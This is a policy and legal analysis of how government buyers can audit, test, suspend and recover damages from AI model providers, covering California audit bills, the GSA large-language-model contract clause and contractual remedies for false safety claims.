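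AB 1405 bars an auditor from any engagement in which a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. The audit report must state its limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards, and the auditor must keep it for at least ten years. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of these requirements. The penalty for a confirmed violation is removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority.

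SB 813 adds a voluntary tier for "independent verification organizations" that show the state their expertise in assessing AI risks. They must report each year on their methods, their governance and any funding that bears on their independence. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria. Mondaq gives two opening dates for the register of ordinary auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Companies have a reason to volunteer, because a court hearing a claim about harm from a model may treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive. The state must let companies reuse suitable earlier audits, including those under ISO 42001, after an analysis of what those audits did not cover. If that analysis is lax, the new scheme will have the same weaknesses as certificates.

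### Who pays, and how much assurance

California's rule on financial interests probably still allows the usual arrangement, in which a company hires and pays its own auditor, since few voluntary audits would happen otherwise. That arrangement has a poor record. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment, published in 2013, on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

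The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Emissions are also easier to measure twice than a company's safety culture. Still, an AI buyer can copy all three changes by choosing the reviewer, paying the fee itself and having someone else repeat a few of the checks. DORA makes an exception for the smallest financial firms, which may agree to leave audits to an independent third party that the provider appoints. This saves the firms money but creates the same conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits.

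Buyers also need to know how thorough an audit was. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, in which the auditor reports finding no sign of a serious error, from reasonable assurance, which requires far more checking and supports a positive opinion. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four levels for audits of frontier developers. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

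Newsom's September order asked experts to consider oversight towards the upper end of that scale, with verifiers stationed inside frontier companies and independent checks of their safety frameworks and risk assessments. No state agency could obtain this through a $2 million contract with an integrator, but an agency can require its own reviewer to state which kind of assurance the report gives, how many records were sampled and what the provider withheld.

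## The US federal clause for language models

The benefits agency does not have to draft every term itself. Since 19 October 2026 the U.S. General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, has had a standard clause for language models. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". GSA wrote it mainly to protect government data, but it also includes rights to test a model, stop using it and learn when it changes.

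GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation after another round of public comment, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA is also adding it to the Federal Supply Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, through bulk amendments, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

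These rules don't cover a state's own contract, but the benefits agency can copy the text into one. An integrator that also sells to federal departments may already have accepted the same text.

### Which purchases the clause covers

According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies if the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Government data means anything the government, or someone acting for it, submits to the model, plus the model's answers. The benefits assistant would meet both conditions, since its main job is to produce answers and notes for the agency.

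The clause is "self-deleting", meaning it drops out of the contract without an amendment, when a contractor uses a model only for internal work, such as drafting staff emails, or when the model is incidental to the product. A contracting officer can decide to keep the clause anyway.

Incidental features are harder to classify. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the exception as covering model functions that the government does not require, access or use to process its data. The maintenance-tracking software that GAO examined came with a chatbot nobody had requested, which looks incidental, but if employees typed case notes into it, the contractor could no longer easily rely on the exception. An agency copying the clause should name the products it covers at the outset.

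### Testing and suspension

The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Under the first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government would test the live system, configured as its own staff used it, at any time and with its own benchmarks. The contractor had to supply tools and interfaces for running the tests automatically. The government would own the test data and would not have to show it to the contractor.

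The benefits agency should copy those details, because a right to test is of little use if the integrator's interface accepts only 20 requests an hour. It should also delete the word "automated", because a specialist who spends a day improvising ways around the content filter may not be conducting an automated assessment.

If the agency dislikes what it finds, it can suspend use of the model "at any time". The drafts of March and June 2026 allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with "performance issues", so the contractor could dispute whether there were any. Now the agency does not have to prove a breach. If the quarterly test of the 1% warranty produced 30 harmful answers in 3,000, an inconclusive result, an agency with the GSA clause could suspend the assistant that afternoon while its reviewer ran a second test.

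Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the firmer right because AI tools often behave unexpectedly, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Providers can reasonably object, though, that an agency can suspend their product and damage their reputation over a secret test of a factor that no document defines. The agency could soften this by giving a written reason within a few days of suspending, without revealing the test requests. It should also state whether fees stop during a suspension, since the right to stop using a product may not include the right to stop paying for it.

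### Records of what the model did

The contractor must give the government "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight, intervention and tracing what the system did. If the system reasons in steps, retrieves documents or acts as an agent, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps through an interface that other software can query and, if the system has a user interface, on screen. The contractor must also give administrators an audit trail. MeriTalk notes that the duty covers recorded steps and does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

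A useful summary of the benefits assistant's work would show that it opened a family's file, searched the eligibility manual, found last year's income table and drafted a refusal. A caseworker could see the mistake without access to the model's reasoning. The March draft would have required more, including why a request went to one model rather than another, and links to every source with the relevant excerpts. An agency should at least restore the source links, because a summary that reads "searched the manual" would not show which year's table the assistant used.

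The final clause also gives the government fewer rights in the logs. In March, GSA counted logs and metadata as "data outputs", which the government would own. Mondaq reports that the final definition excludes them. The government still owns the questions and answers, but to investigate a bad answer, a reviewer also needs to know which model version produced it and whether the filter was on. Unless the audit trail records those facts, the agency will have to ask the contractor for them, so the contract should list them.

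The contractor must also supply documents on request. The March list included system cards, known limitations, performance measures and the methods used to test for political bias. It covered only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a contractor that had never tested for wrong eligibility answers would have had nothing on them to hand over. GSA added an exception for trade secrets in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

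### The deadlines for notice

Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop give the main deadlines:

| Event | When the contractor must notify the government |
|---|---|
| Planned material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days before |
| The model's developer retires it | 5 business days after the developer's notice |
| Material change that weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less accurate | Within 7 calendar days |
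| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor actually knows of it |
| Security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

Suppose the developer announces on Monday 1 March 2027 that it will retire the assistant's model on 31 March. The integrator has until 8 March to tell the agency, which leaves 23 days before the old model is retired. The integrator must also use its best efforts to provide access to the replacement. If it succeeds, the agency has time to run the 3,000-request test before applicants start using the new model.

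The seven-day notice has two weaknesses. In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change. If the final clause works the same way, a contractor that never tests its guardrails may never have anything to report. The notice can also arrive after the change. If the integrator loosens a content filter, and this does not count as a material change that needs 30 days' warning, an assistant that handles 2,000 conversations a day could handle 14,000 before the agency is told. The sample warranty's duty to retest after every listed change, including filter changes, would catch most such cases.

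The 72-hour rule for incidents is also narrow. The June draft covered any incident affecting a contractor or third party that handled government data. The final clause covers incidents that affect a model used for the contract and may harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The integrator must report it if the assistant shows one family another family's file, but probably doesn't have to if the assistant wrongly tells 3,000 families that they do not qualify for food aid, because that isn't a security breach. The benefits agency should therefore write its own definition of an incident that includes harmful or wrong answers once they exceed a stated number.

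Contractors must preserve evidence of a security incident for 90 days. That is long enough for an investigation that starts promptly, but an annual audit may come too late. The agency could extend the period to 18 months for the assistant's complaint log, which would take up very little storage.

### Which terms win, and who pays to leave

The clause overrides any conflicting contractor policies, terms of service or click-through agreements because GSA put it in the highest rank of documents in a federal commercial contract. Software companies had objected that this clashed with the government's policy of buying commercial products on standard commercial terms. GSA responded by adding that the clause supplements the usual federal terms without replacing them, but Mondaq points out that it still overrides the contractor's own agreements. If the integrator's standard terms banned automated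 probing, the agency could still run its tests.

If an agency ends the contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may owe the cost of removing the system (decommissioning costs). FedScoop reports a cap of 25% of the affected order. For the benefits assistant, the cap would be $500,000 on a one-year order of $2 million, or $1.5 million if the agency ordered all three years at once. The March draft had no cap, but it charged contractors these costs only if they had failed to follow principles of political neutrality, so a contractor that let its safety filters lapse would have owed nothing under that provision. FedScoop's description of the final version doesn't mention this restriction.

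### How the clause changed

GSA published its first draft in March 2026, a second for comment on 17 June, and the final text in September.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All purchases of AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Purchases in which the model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
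| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow "unbiased AI principles" | Detailed mandatory duties | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until problems are fixed | Until problems are fixed | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | 25% of the order |
| Suppliers covered | Every company behind the AI system | Four defined roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |

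The most contested part of the March draft was a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft barred the system from refusing a request on the basis of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the company behind the model. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft alongside the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the department reportedly demanded to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes".

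GSA limited the ban on refusals by stating that it did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. Refusals learned in training could therefore stay, but contractors would probably have had to remove separate filters that enforced the developer's usage policy. For example, if a developer prohibited using its model to track individuals and enforced the rule with a filter, a federal office with lawful authority to track benefit applicants could have insisted that the contractor remove the filter. The same draft required contractors to warn the government when guardrails weakened, so an agency could have demanded a change that the contractor was required to warn it about.

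GSA had narrowed the licence by June. In its August comments, the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed that change and the better protection for contractors' intellectual property (PSC, 2026). GSA had also dropped an outright ban on AI components made or controlled outside the United States, which had been heavily criticised. The final clause requires contractors to maximise their use of American systems and to disclose whether anyone modified the model because of a foreign government's request or rules.

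Industry and civil-society groups both criticized the neutrality rules, for different reasons. BSA, a software industry association, called them "infeasible". The Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the policy group Upturn raised them as a key concern in a joint letter. Tillipman's reaction to the rules' removal from most of the final clause was "Hallelujah". She told FedScoop that GSA had limited room because an executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles. She added that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually".

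The critics were not fully satisfied. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but objects to "unsolicited ideological content" because officials could decide that almost any view is ideological and drop a vendor over it. Anex-Ries thinks the final wording is much less open to political abuse than the earlier drafts, but that an administration could still read the duty of objectivity broadly to pressure a vendor. Their concern also applies to safety testing, because the same sentence covers both subjects. A provider that receives a suspension notice citing "other factors" can't tell whether its product gave dangerous answers or unwelcome ones. The benefits agency could avoid this by listing its test categories in a schedule and leaving out the ideological one.

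Tillipman also influenced the final text directly. At GSA's listening session in July, she proposed a test for deciding which records of the government's AI use deserve protection, and the final definition of "government usage context" closely follows it. The definition covers records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works. A list of the times at which fraud investigators queried the assistant might qualify, even if it contained none of their questions.

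Linking other changes to particular comments involves some guesswork, because GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and does not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its revisions. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency wanted to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify definitions and make the clause easier to use in commercial purchases. Those reasons explain the narrower scope and lighter reporting rules better than they explain the stronger right to suspend, which makes a contractor's position less secure.

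Opinions also differed about GSA's decision to act before completing formal rulemaking. Tillipman defended it, arguing that the government had gone too long without adequate protections and that industry had already had a fair chance to comment. McSherry thought GSA should have followed the full process first. Anex-Ries worried that federal staff and vendors might not be ready for this new kind of clause.

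### Passing the duties to the model developer

The agency's contract binds the integrator, but much of the information the clause requires comes from the model developer. The clause addresses this through flowdown, in which the integrator passes requirements on to its suppliers in their contracts.

The June draft assigned duties by role to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's requirements reached through the entire supply chain, including companies with no part in the government's contract. BSA objected that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers, which are often far larger than the companies that build on their models. Nvidia's head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data,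 not the model's authorship". GSA adopted much the same principle in the final clause, which passes the duties to any subcontractor that helps design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI system, but only to the extent that it handles government data.

The benefits assistant sends applicants' questions and files to the model developer's servers, so the developer handles the data and the integrator must pass the terms on. The developer may simply refuse, since one integrator with a $2 million contract has little influence over it. To keep its own promises, the integrator needs at least these commitments from the developer:

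- **Warning of changes.** The integrator needs more than 30 days' notice before the developer replaces the model. Where the developer offers fixed versions, the integrator can choose one and switch when it is ready, at least until the developer retires it.
- **Fast reports of security incidents.** The integrator has 72 hours from discovery to report an incident, and the agency may argue that the developer's discovery started the clock. A duty on the developer to report within 24 hours would leave time to investigate.
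- **Permission for the government's tests.** The GSA clause overrides the integrator's terms, but it cannot rewrite a contract between the integrator and the developer. If that contract forbids attempts to bypass safeguards, the developer could close the account while the agency's test was running.
- **Limits on the use and storage of data.** The developer must not train on the agency's data for other purposes. It must also delete the data at the end of the contract, along with any weights fine-tuned for the agency and any backups.
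- **Disclosure of foreign influence.** The integrator must report changes made for foreign governments, which it may have no means of detecting itself.

The standard of care gives the integrator some relief. It must use "best efforts" to check its subcontractors, but it can rely on their attestations and on existing evidence such as FedRAMP authorisations or audit reports. It is still responsible for carrying out the clause. If a developer changes its model without warning, the integrator may have to explain why it missed a notice it had no chance to send.

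Before it signs, an integrator in that position should list the commitments it could not get. The March draft let the parties to an individual order agree to revise the paragraphs on data rights, privacy, portability and changes to the model, but it did not list the paragraph on testing and suspension among them. The same division is sensible for the benefits agency. It could accept ten days' notice of a new model instead of thirty if the integrator could not promise more, but it should not give up the right to test the model or switch it off.

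Tying the duties to data works better for privacy than for safety. A company that never receives a family's file cannot leak it, but the developer knows which dangerous requests its model answered during training and which tests the model failed, whether or not it later receives applicants' files. If the integrator ran the same model on its own servers, the developer would handle no government data and owe no duties under the clause, even though the model's safety would be unchanged.

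### Open models

That arrangement is common with open models, which anyone can download. GSA defines a "fully open model" as one whose architecture, weights, code and training data are open to public inspection, and an "open-weight model" as one whose weights are public but whose training code and data are not. Most well-known models that companies describe as open are open-weight models.

Contractors do not have to pass the requirements on origin, ownership and foreign control down to fully open models or open-source software components. This exception does not cover open-weight models. A plausible reason is that anyone can inspect a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering, while a buyer of an open-weight model has to trust the developer's account of its training.

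The Professional Services Council had warned that flowdown was unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may not know who is using their work. The final text partly eases this problem. It defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and handles government data, so a developer that only published its weights seems to fall outside the definition. The integrator would then have nobody to pass the terms to, but it would still have to investigate whether the model had been changed for a foreign government, perhaps using only a download page and a technical report.

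With an open-weight model on the integrator's servers, the developer cannot replace the model without warning, close the reviewer's account or see the test requests. But nobody has a duty to tell the benefits agency when the developer discovers a flaw, so the agency should require the integrator to monitor the developer's public notices and report any that affect the version in use.

### How far the clause helps a safety reviewer

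The clause gives a right to test a deployed system but does little to guarantee access before a new version reaches users. Under the March draft, contractors had to make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a major new version, and 15 days with a minor one, before they withdrew the old one. Fifteen days is about ten working days, the same period the sample access clause allows. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy GSA's combination of notice, access to the replacement and buyer-run tests, but without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power. A company with one small subscription may get only the notice.

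The clause gives outside reviewers no rights of their own. The government has the right to test and can presumably hire someone to do it, but the clause does not protect that person if the developer sues them or closes their account. Unlike Article 20 of the EU model clauses, it does not provide for interviews with the contractor's engineers or visits to the contractor's offices.

The clause also does not give the reviewer a right to publish. Under the March draft, the government had to keep the contractor's confidential documents secret unless the law required disclosure, but it owned its benchmarks and test data. An agency that copied both rules could probably publish failure rates from its own tests while withholding the provider's internal reports, but stating this in the contract would be safer.

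The clause's most serious omission is a warranty that the contractor's safety claims are true. The contractor promises only reasonable efforts towards accuracy, and the clause sets no maximum failure rate. Suppose the contractor, on request, supplies a system card stating that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests, but the agency measures 80% in its own test. The agency can suspend the assistant that day, but to recover money it would have to show that the contractor broke some other promise, because the clause does not make the system card a warranty. The benefits agency can fix this by adding one sentence in which the integrator warrants that every document it supplies about the model's safety is accurate and complete for the version in use.

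## What the buyer can do when a safety claim proves false

Suppose the integrator has given the benefits agency two warranties: the 1% limit on harmful answers, and a promise to test every release before launch. In March the reviewer's test produces 70 harmful answers in 3,000 requests, well above the 40 that show a breach. An audit then finds that the integrator launched three of its last eight releases untested, although it had told the agency in writing that it tested them all. The agency can prove that both claims were false, and its options depend on the remedies in the contract.

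### From a correction plan to termination

The UK government's model contract for complex services has an unusually full set of remedies. The government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025) suggests using it for contracts above about £20 million, but a smaller buyer can borrow individual terms.

The mildest remedy is a correction plan. Under the UK Government's *Core Terms* (2025), a supplier must report a material failure within three working days of learning of it. It then has ten more working days to submit a draft plan that explains the root cause, even if it denies responsibility. The buyer only has to describe the failure clearly enough for the supplier to know what to fix. It can reject a plan that is vague or too slow. But once the buyer accepts a plan, it can no longer end the contract over that failure unless the supplier fails to carry the plan out or another ground for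 termination applies. The benefits agency should therefore accept a plan only if it includes a deadline and a new test.

Withholding payment puts more pressure on the supplier. For some performance measures, the British terms let the buyer hold back a proportionate part of the fee until the supplier has fixed a material failure. The buyer must then pay it. The buyer has to show that the supplier missed the agreed level, but does not have to prove a loss. The supplier must keep the service running in the meantime. A buyer that withholds money without good grounds may be in breach, so the contract should specify which test result allows withholding.

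Service credits permanently reduce the fee according to a formula. Again the buyer needs only the measurement. If the agency's contract gave a 5% credit for each month in which the assistant missed its safety target, the integrator would lose about $8,300 a month, which it might find cheaper than hiring people to test each release. Contracts often make credits the buyer's only financial remedy, in which case the integrator would owe only a small discount for a false claim. The British terms also do this, but with exceptions, including when the supplier has "fraudulently misreported" its performance or the buyer has had to compensate third parties.

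Liquidated damages are a sum, agreed in advance, that a party must pay for a given breach. The agency has to prove the breach but not the size of its loss. This suits promises about process, where the loss is often hard to measure, as when the integrator skipped a test in January.

The proof the agency needs for a refund depends on the contract. A clause could make fees repayable from the date of the last successful test. If the assistant passed in December and failed in March, the agency would get back three months' fees, or $500,000. Without such a clause, the agency may have to undo the whole contract for misrepresentation. In US law, the agency would generally have to show that the safety claim was fraudulent or material, and that it was justified in relying on the claim.

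An indemnity is a promise to cover the buyer's liability to other people. Business Law Today (2024) recommends one alongside warranties, because the two protect against different losses. If families sue the agency over wrong advice, the agency has to show that the indemnity's wording covers their claims. An indemnity limited to copyright claims would not cover them.

To end the contract for cause, the agency normally has to show a material breach that the integrator did not correct in time. The contract can define in advance what counts as material. The California Judicial Branch's *GenAI Contract Provisions*, sample terms for the state's courts to use in their contracts, let a court treat a contractor's failure to disclose generative AI as a material breach if the failure has serious effects.

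How long a supplier should have to correct a breach is disputed. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that GSA's June draft set no correction period before a contractor became liable for the cost of removing a system. The association, which represents companies that sell to the federal government, suggested 30 or 60 days. That is fair to a supplier with a fixable fault, but the agency needs the right to switch the system off while the integrator repairs it. Otherwise, an assistant that handles 2,000 conversations a day would handle 60,000 in 30 days.

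The most expensive remedy makes the provider pay for the move to a replacement. The British terms let the buyer claim the extra cost of replacement services for the rest of the contract. If 18 months remained and a rival charged $2.4 million a year instead of $2 million, the agency could claim $600,000. It would have to show that the integrator's breach caused the switch and that the agency took reasonable steps to keep the cost down. GSA's clause caps a related cost, that of removing a system, at 25% of the order.

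A provider can defend itself against most of these claims by showing that the buyer caused the failure. If the agency supplied an outdated eligibility manual, the British terms would treat the supplier as having met its targets to the extent that the manual caused the shortfall. The agency should therefore keep dated copies of everything it gives the integrator.

### The rule against penalties

A fixed sum spares the agency from proving its loss, but common-law courts refuse to enforce one meant to punish. The usual US statement of this rule is section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law. Its first subsection, quoted by the Court of Appeals of Washington (1989), requires the sum to be "reasonable in the light of the anticipated or actual loss" and the difficulty of proving that loss. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-718*, that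 state's version of the Uniform Commercial Code rule for goods, reasonableness also depends on whether the buyer could practicably get an adequate remedy another way. Both rules make an unreasonably large sum unenforceable.

The UK Supreme Court changed English law on contractual penalties in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. When he broke the promise, he lost the last two instalments of the price under the contract. The court upheld the clause even though the amount bore no relation to the buyer's loss, because the group's value depended on its goodwill and the buyer had a legitimate interest in protecting it. In a case decided at the same time, the court upheld an £85 charge on a motorist who overstayed a two-hour parking limit by almost an hour. The car park's operator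 and the landowners had a legitimate interest in the charge beyond recovering any loss, and the amount was not extravagant.

English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. A buyer may try to influence the provider's conduct but, according to the Estates Gazette summary of the judgment, has no proper interest in simply punishing a provider that breaks its promise.

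The benefits agency has a better argument under the English test. It cannot watch the integrator's engineers, so it has an interest in honest test records that goes beyond any loss it could calculate. A US court would focus more on the financial loss, but the difficulty of proving that loss would help the agency there too.

Many civil-law countries allow contractual penalties but let judges adjust them. In France, a judge can reduce a manifestly excessive penalty or raise one that is absurdly low. A German court can reduce a disproportionate penalty if the party that owes it asks, but generally not if a merchant promised it in the course of business, and most AI providers would count as merchants. Penalties in a buyer's standard terms are subject to a separate fairness test. A French or German buyer can therefore include a larger sum with less risk of losing all of it.

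A buyer under US law should start from an estimate of its costs. If the integrator skips a release test, the agency has to run its own, at about $3,000 for 30 hours of a reviewer's time. It also has to recheck perhaps 400 recent case notes at half an hour each, which costs $12,000 at $60 an hour. The clause could read:

> For each release put into service without the test in Schedule D, the provider will pay the buyer $15,000. The parties estimate this as the cost of testing the release and rechecking 400 case notes, which would be hard to prove exactly. The sum does not cover compensation to applicants or the cost of reopening their cases, which the buyer may claim separately.

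The sum increases with the number of skipped tests and covers only the named losses. A flat $500,000 for any breach, from a late report to a forged one, would be much easier to challenge. Under the British terms, the supplier also acknowledges that it took legal advice on the largest deduction, accepts it as commercially justifiable and was able to price the risk. This acknowledgement is useful evidence, but it would not make a plainly disproportionate sum enforceable.

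Buyers can also make part of the price depend on safety. The agency could pay a fixed $1.7 million a year, plus $75,000 for each quarter in which the assistant passes its test and the integrator shows complete release records. The yearly total can still reach $2 million, but the integrator has to earn $300,000 of it. In *Cavendish* the court treated the lost instalments as an adjustment of the price rather than a remedy for breach, which put the clause outside the penalty rule. But English courts look at the substance of a clause, so a $1.9 million "safety bonus" on a $100,000 fee would be open to challenge as a penalty.

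A clause that multiplies the buyer's loss is likely to fail in the United States. Texas courts reject clauses that set damages at a multiple of the actual loss, according to Alexi's *Are liquidated damages clauses enforceable in Texas*, because the parties must be able to work out the real loss to apply the multiple. The agency therefore could not demand five times its loss on the ground that it catches only one false claim in five.

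### Caps, exclusions and disclaimers

Under a cap of one year's fees, the agency can recover at most $2 million, however much it loses. The British model contract sets the general cap at 150% of a year's charges, or $3 million in this example, and raises it to 200% for certain deliberate breaches. Service credits and similar deductions do not count toward the cap.

The wording of a liability cap can matter as much as the percentage. If the cap equals "fees paid in the previous 12 months", an agency that discovers a false claim in the second month may have paid only $167,000, and can recover no more than that. The British guidance suggests using a minimum figure or the estimated charges for the first year.

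Contracts also commonly exclude "indirect" or "consequential" losses, and the integrator could argue that these include staff overtime and payments to families. The British terms exclude indirect loss but list items the buyer can still recover, including extra administrative costs, wasted spending, compensation paid to third parties and fines. The agency should copy this list because it covers the agency's worst losses.

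A disclaimer can defeat a claim before the cap matters. Minnesota Lawyer's *AI vendor contracts shift risk to businesses, lawyers warn* (2025) notes that providers often state that results are "for informational purposes only". Providers also often give no warranty tied to performance, which would leave the agency with no broken promise to sue on. By contrast, the California courts' sample terms make the contractor liable for any hallucination that harms its work. No provider of a language model can prevent every hallucination, so a provider would have to refuse such terms, charge a high price or hope that nobody enforces them.

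The available figures suggest that AI buyers usually have less protection than buyers of other software. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack used data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Of the AI contracts studied, 88% capped the provider's liability, compared with 81% of online software contracts generally. Only 17% warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of online software contracts. Mack writes that the caps are often fixed amounts below industry norms, but the published percentages don't measure the size of the caps. The sample was limited and may not be typical.

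Supporters of liability caps usually argue that unlimited liability deters bidders and raises prices. The British guidance accepts this and allows only a few exceptions, mostly for risks that the supplier alone controls. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued similarly, from the seller's side, that contractors should answer only for matters within their control. Both principles support treating the agency's two claims differently. The integrator does not fully control how often someone else's model gives a harmful answer, so the ordinary cap is reasonable there. But it fully controls whether it reports its own testing truthfully, so the agency can fairly ask for a much higher cap on false statements of that kind, or no cap. The National Law Review describes a compromise called a "supercap", a multiple of the general cap for particular types of harm.

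A cap on liability usually does not apply to fraud. English law does not let a party limit its liability for fraudulent misrepresentation. In the United States the rule varies by state, but Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *ABRY Partners* (2006) that a seller could not limit its liability for deliberately lying in the contract. Fraud is hard to prove because the agency would have to show that the integrator knew its statement was false or, in English law, did not care whether it was true. A failed test of the assistant cannot show that, but an email in which an engineer warns a manager that a release has not been tested might. The agency is unlikely to see such an email without an audit right.

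### When a false claim pays

A provider that cares only about money will compare what a false claim brings in with what it is likely to cost. The expected cost is the chance of discovery multiplied by the amount the buyer recovers. Suppose the false claim about release testing is worth $2 million to the integrator, in extra profit and in wages saved by not hiring testers. If the chance of discovery is 20% and the buyer's recovery is capped at a year's fees, $2 million, the expected cost is 0.2 × $2 million, or $0.4 million. The integrator gains $1.6 million on average.

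At that chance of discovery, the agency would have to recover more than $10 million, or five years' fees on a three-year contract, to make the lie unprofitable. Hardly any provider would accept a liability cap that high, and a court would probably treat a fixed sum of that size as a penalty. Better detection alone is not enough, because with a $2 million cap even certain discovery only cancels the provider's gain. The agency needs both a better chance of discovery and a somewhat higher cap.

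Access and audit rights can supply the first. The 3,000-request test will almost always expose a failure rate of 2%. For the claim about release testing, suppose each annual audit checks half of the integrator's process warranties, chosen at random, and spots a false one nine times in ten. The chance of discovery is then 45% a year and 83% over three years. The table compares the results, assuming that the agency's losses are large enough to reach each cap:

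| Chance of discovery | Recovery needed to cancel the $2 million gain | Expected cost with a $2 million cap | With a $3 million cap | With a $4 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 million | $0.4 million | $0.6 million | $0.8 million |
| 50% | $4 million | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | $2.0 million |
| 83% | $2.4 million | $1.7 million | $2.5 million | $3.3 million |
| 100% | $2 million | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $4.0 million |

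With annual audits and the British cap of 150%, the integrator would lose money on average by making the false claim. Three audits at $30,000 each would cost the agency $90,000, which is far easier to obtain than a $10 million cap. Discovery in the first year would also reduce the integrator's gain, because it would have had less time to save on testers.

However, a cap only sets the most the integrator can owe. If the agency can prove $300,000 of loss, an 83% chance of discovery gives an expected cost of about $250,000, however high the cap is. Liquidated damages for the three untested releases would add only $45,000. The safety part of the fee puts more money at risk, because the integrator would have to return up to $900,000 over three years if its records proved false. It may also lose its remaining profit on the contract and some of its other customers. Where federal money is involved,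 the law can triple the damages.

Large sums also put honest providers at risk. If a failed test cost $3 million, a provider that only just kept the 1% promise would owe more than $1.2 million on average for false alarms over 12 quarterly tests, and would add that to its price. The agency should reserve the largest sums for false records and knowingly false statements. For a failed test, it should require a second test and a correction plan, and withhold that quarter's safety payment.

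### Why buyers leave their remedies unused

The calculation assumes that a buyer will enforce the contract once it discovers a false safety claim, but buyers often have reasons not to. Caseworkers may no longer remember how to process claims without the assistant, and the staff who used to do it may have left. If the agency could win a $500,000 refund but would then spend $1.2 million and nine months changing suppliers, it may accept an apology instead of enforcing the contract. The integrator can work this out too. If it puts the chance of enforcement at 30%, the 83% chance of discovery becomes a 25% chance of having to pay, and the expected cost under a $3 million cap falls from $2.5 million to $0.75 million.

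Some of this dependence comes from the contract itself. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) lists warning signs that include terms of five years or more with no affordable exit, renewal dates buried in the fine print, and a vendor that owns the buyer's data or custom code. It recommends a short first term, renewals that depend on performance, and a right to leave on 60 to 90 days' notice. A one-year contract with two optional renewals would be better for the agency than a fixed three-year term, because the agency could decline to renew without proving anything.

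Buyers that cannot leave a contract quickly have some options short of termination. The British terms let a buyer in serious difficulty require an independent adviser, at the supplier's expense, to work alongside the supplier's staff and report back. In exchange, the buyer cannot terminate on that ground for 60 working days. After certain failures, the buyer can also "step in" and run part of the service itself. The agency could not run a developer's hosted model, but it could take over the content filters and the standing instructions if the contract gave it access to them.

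Officials may avoid making a claim out of embarrassment, which is harder to address in a contract. Those who chose the assistant may have praised it to legislators, and a claim against the integrator would publicise their mistake. Automatic remedies help because a service credit can reduce the next invoice, or the agency can withhold an unearned safety payment, without anyone deciding to start a dispute. The contract can also require the reviewer to send every failed test and audit finding to the agency and the state auditor at the same time. An official who wanted to drop the matter would then have to explain why to an auditor who had read the findings.

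## Fines and damages under public law for misleading safety claims

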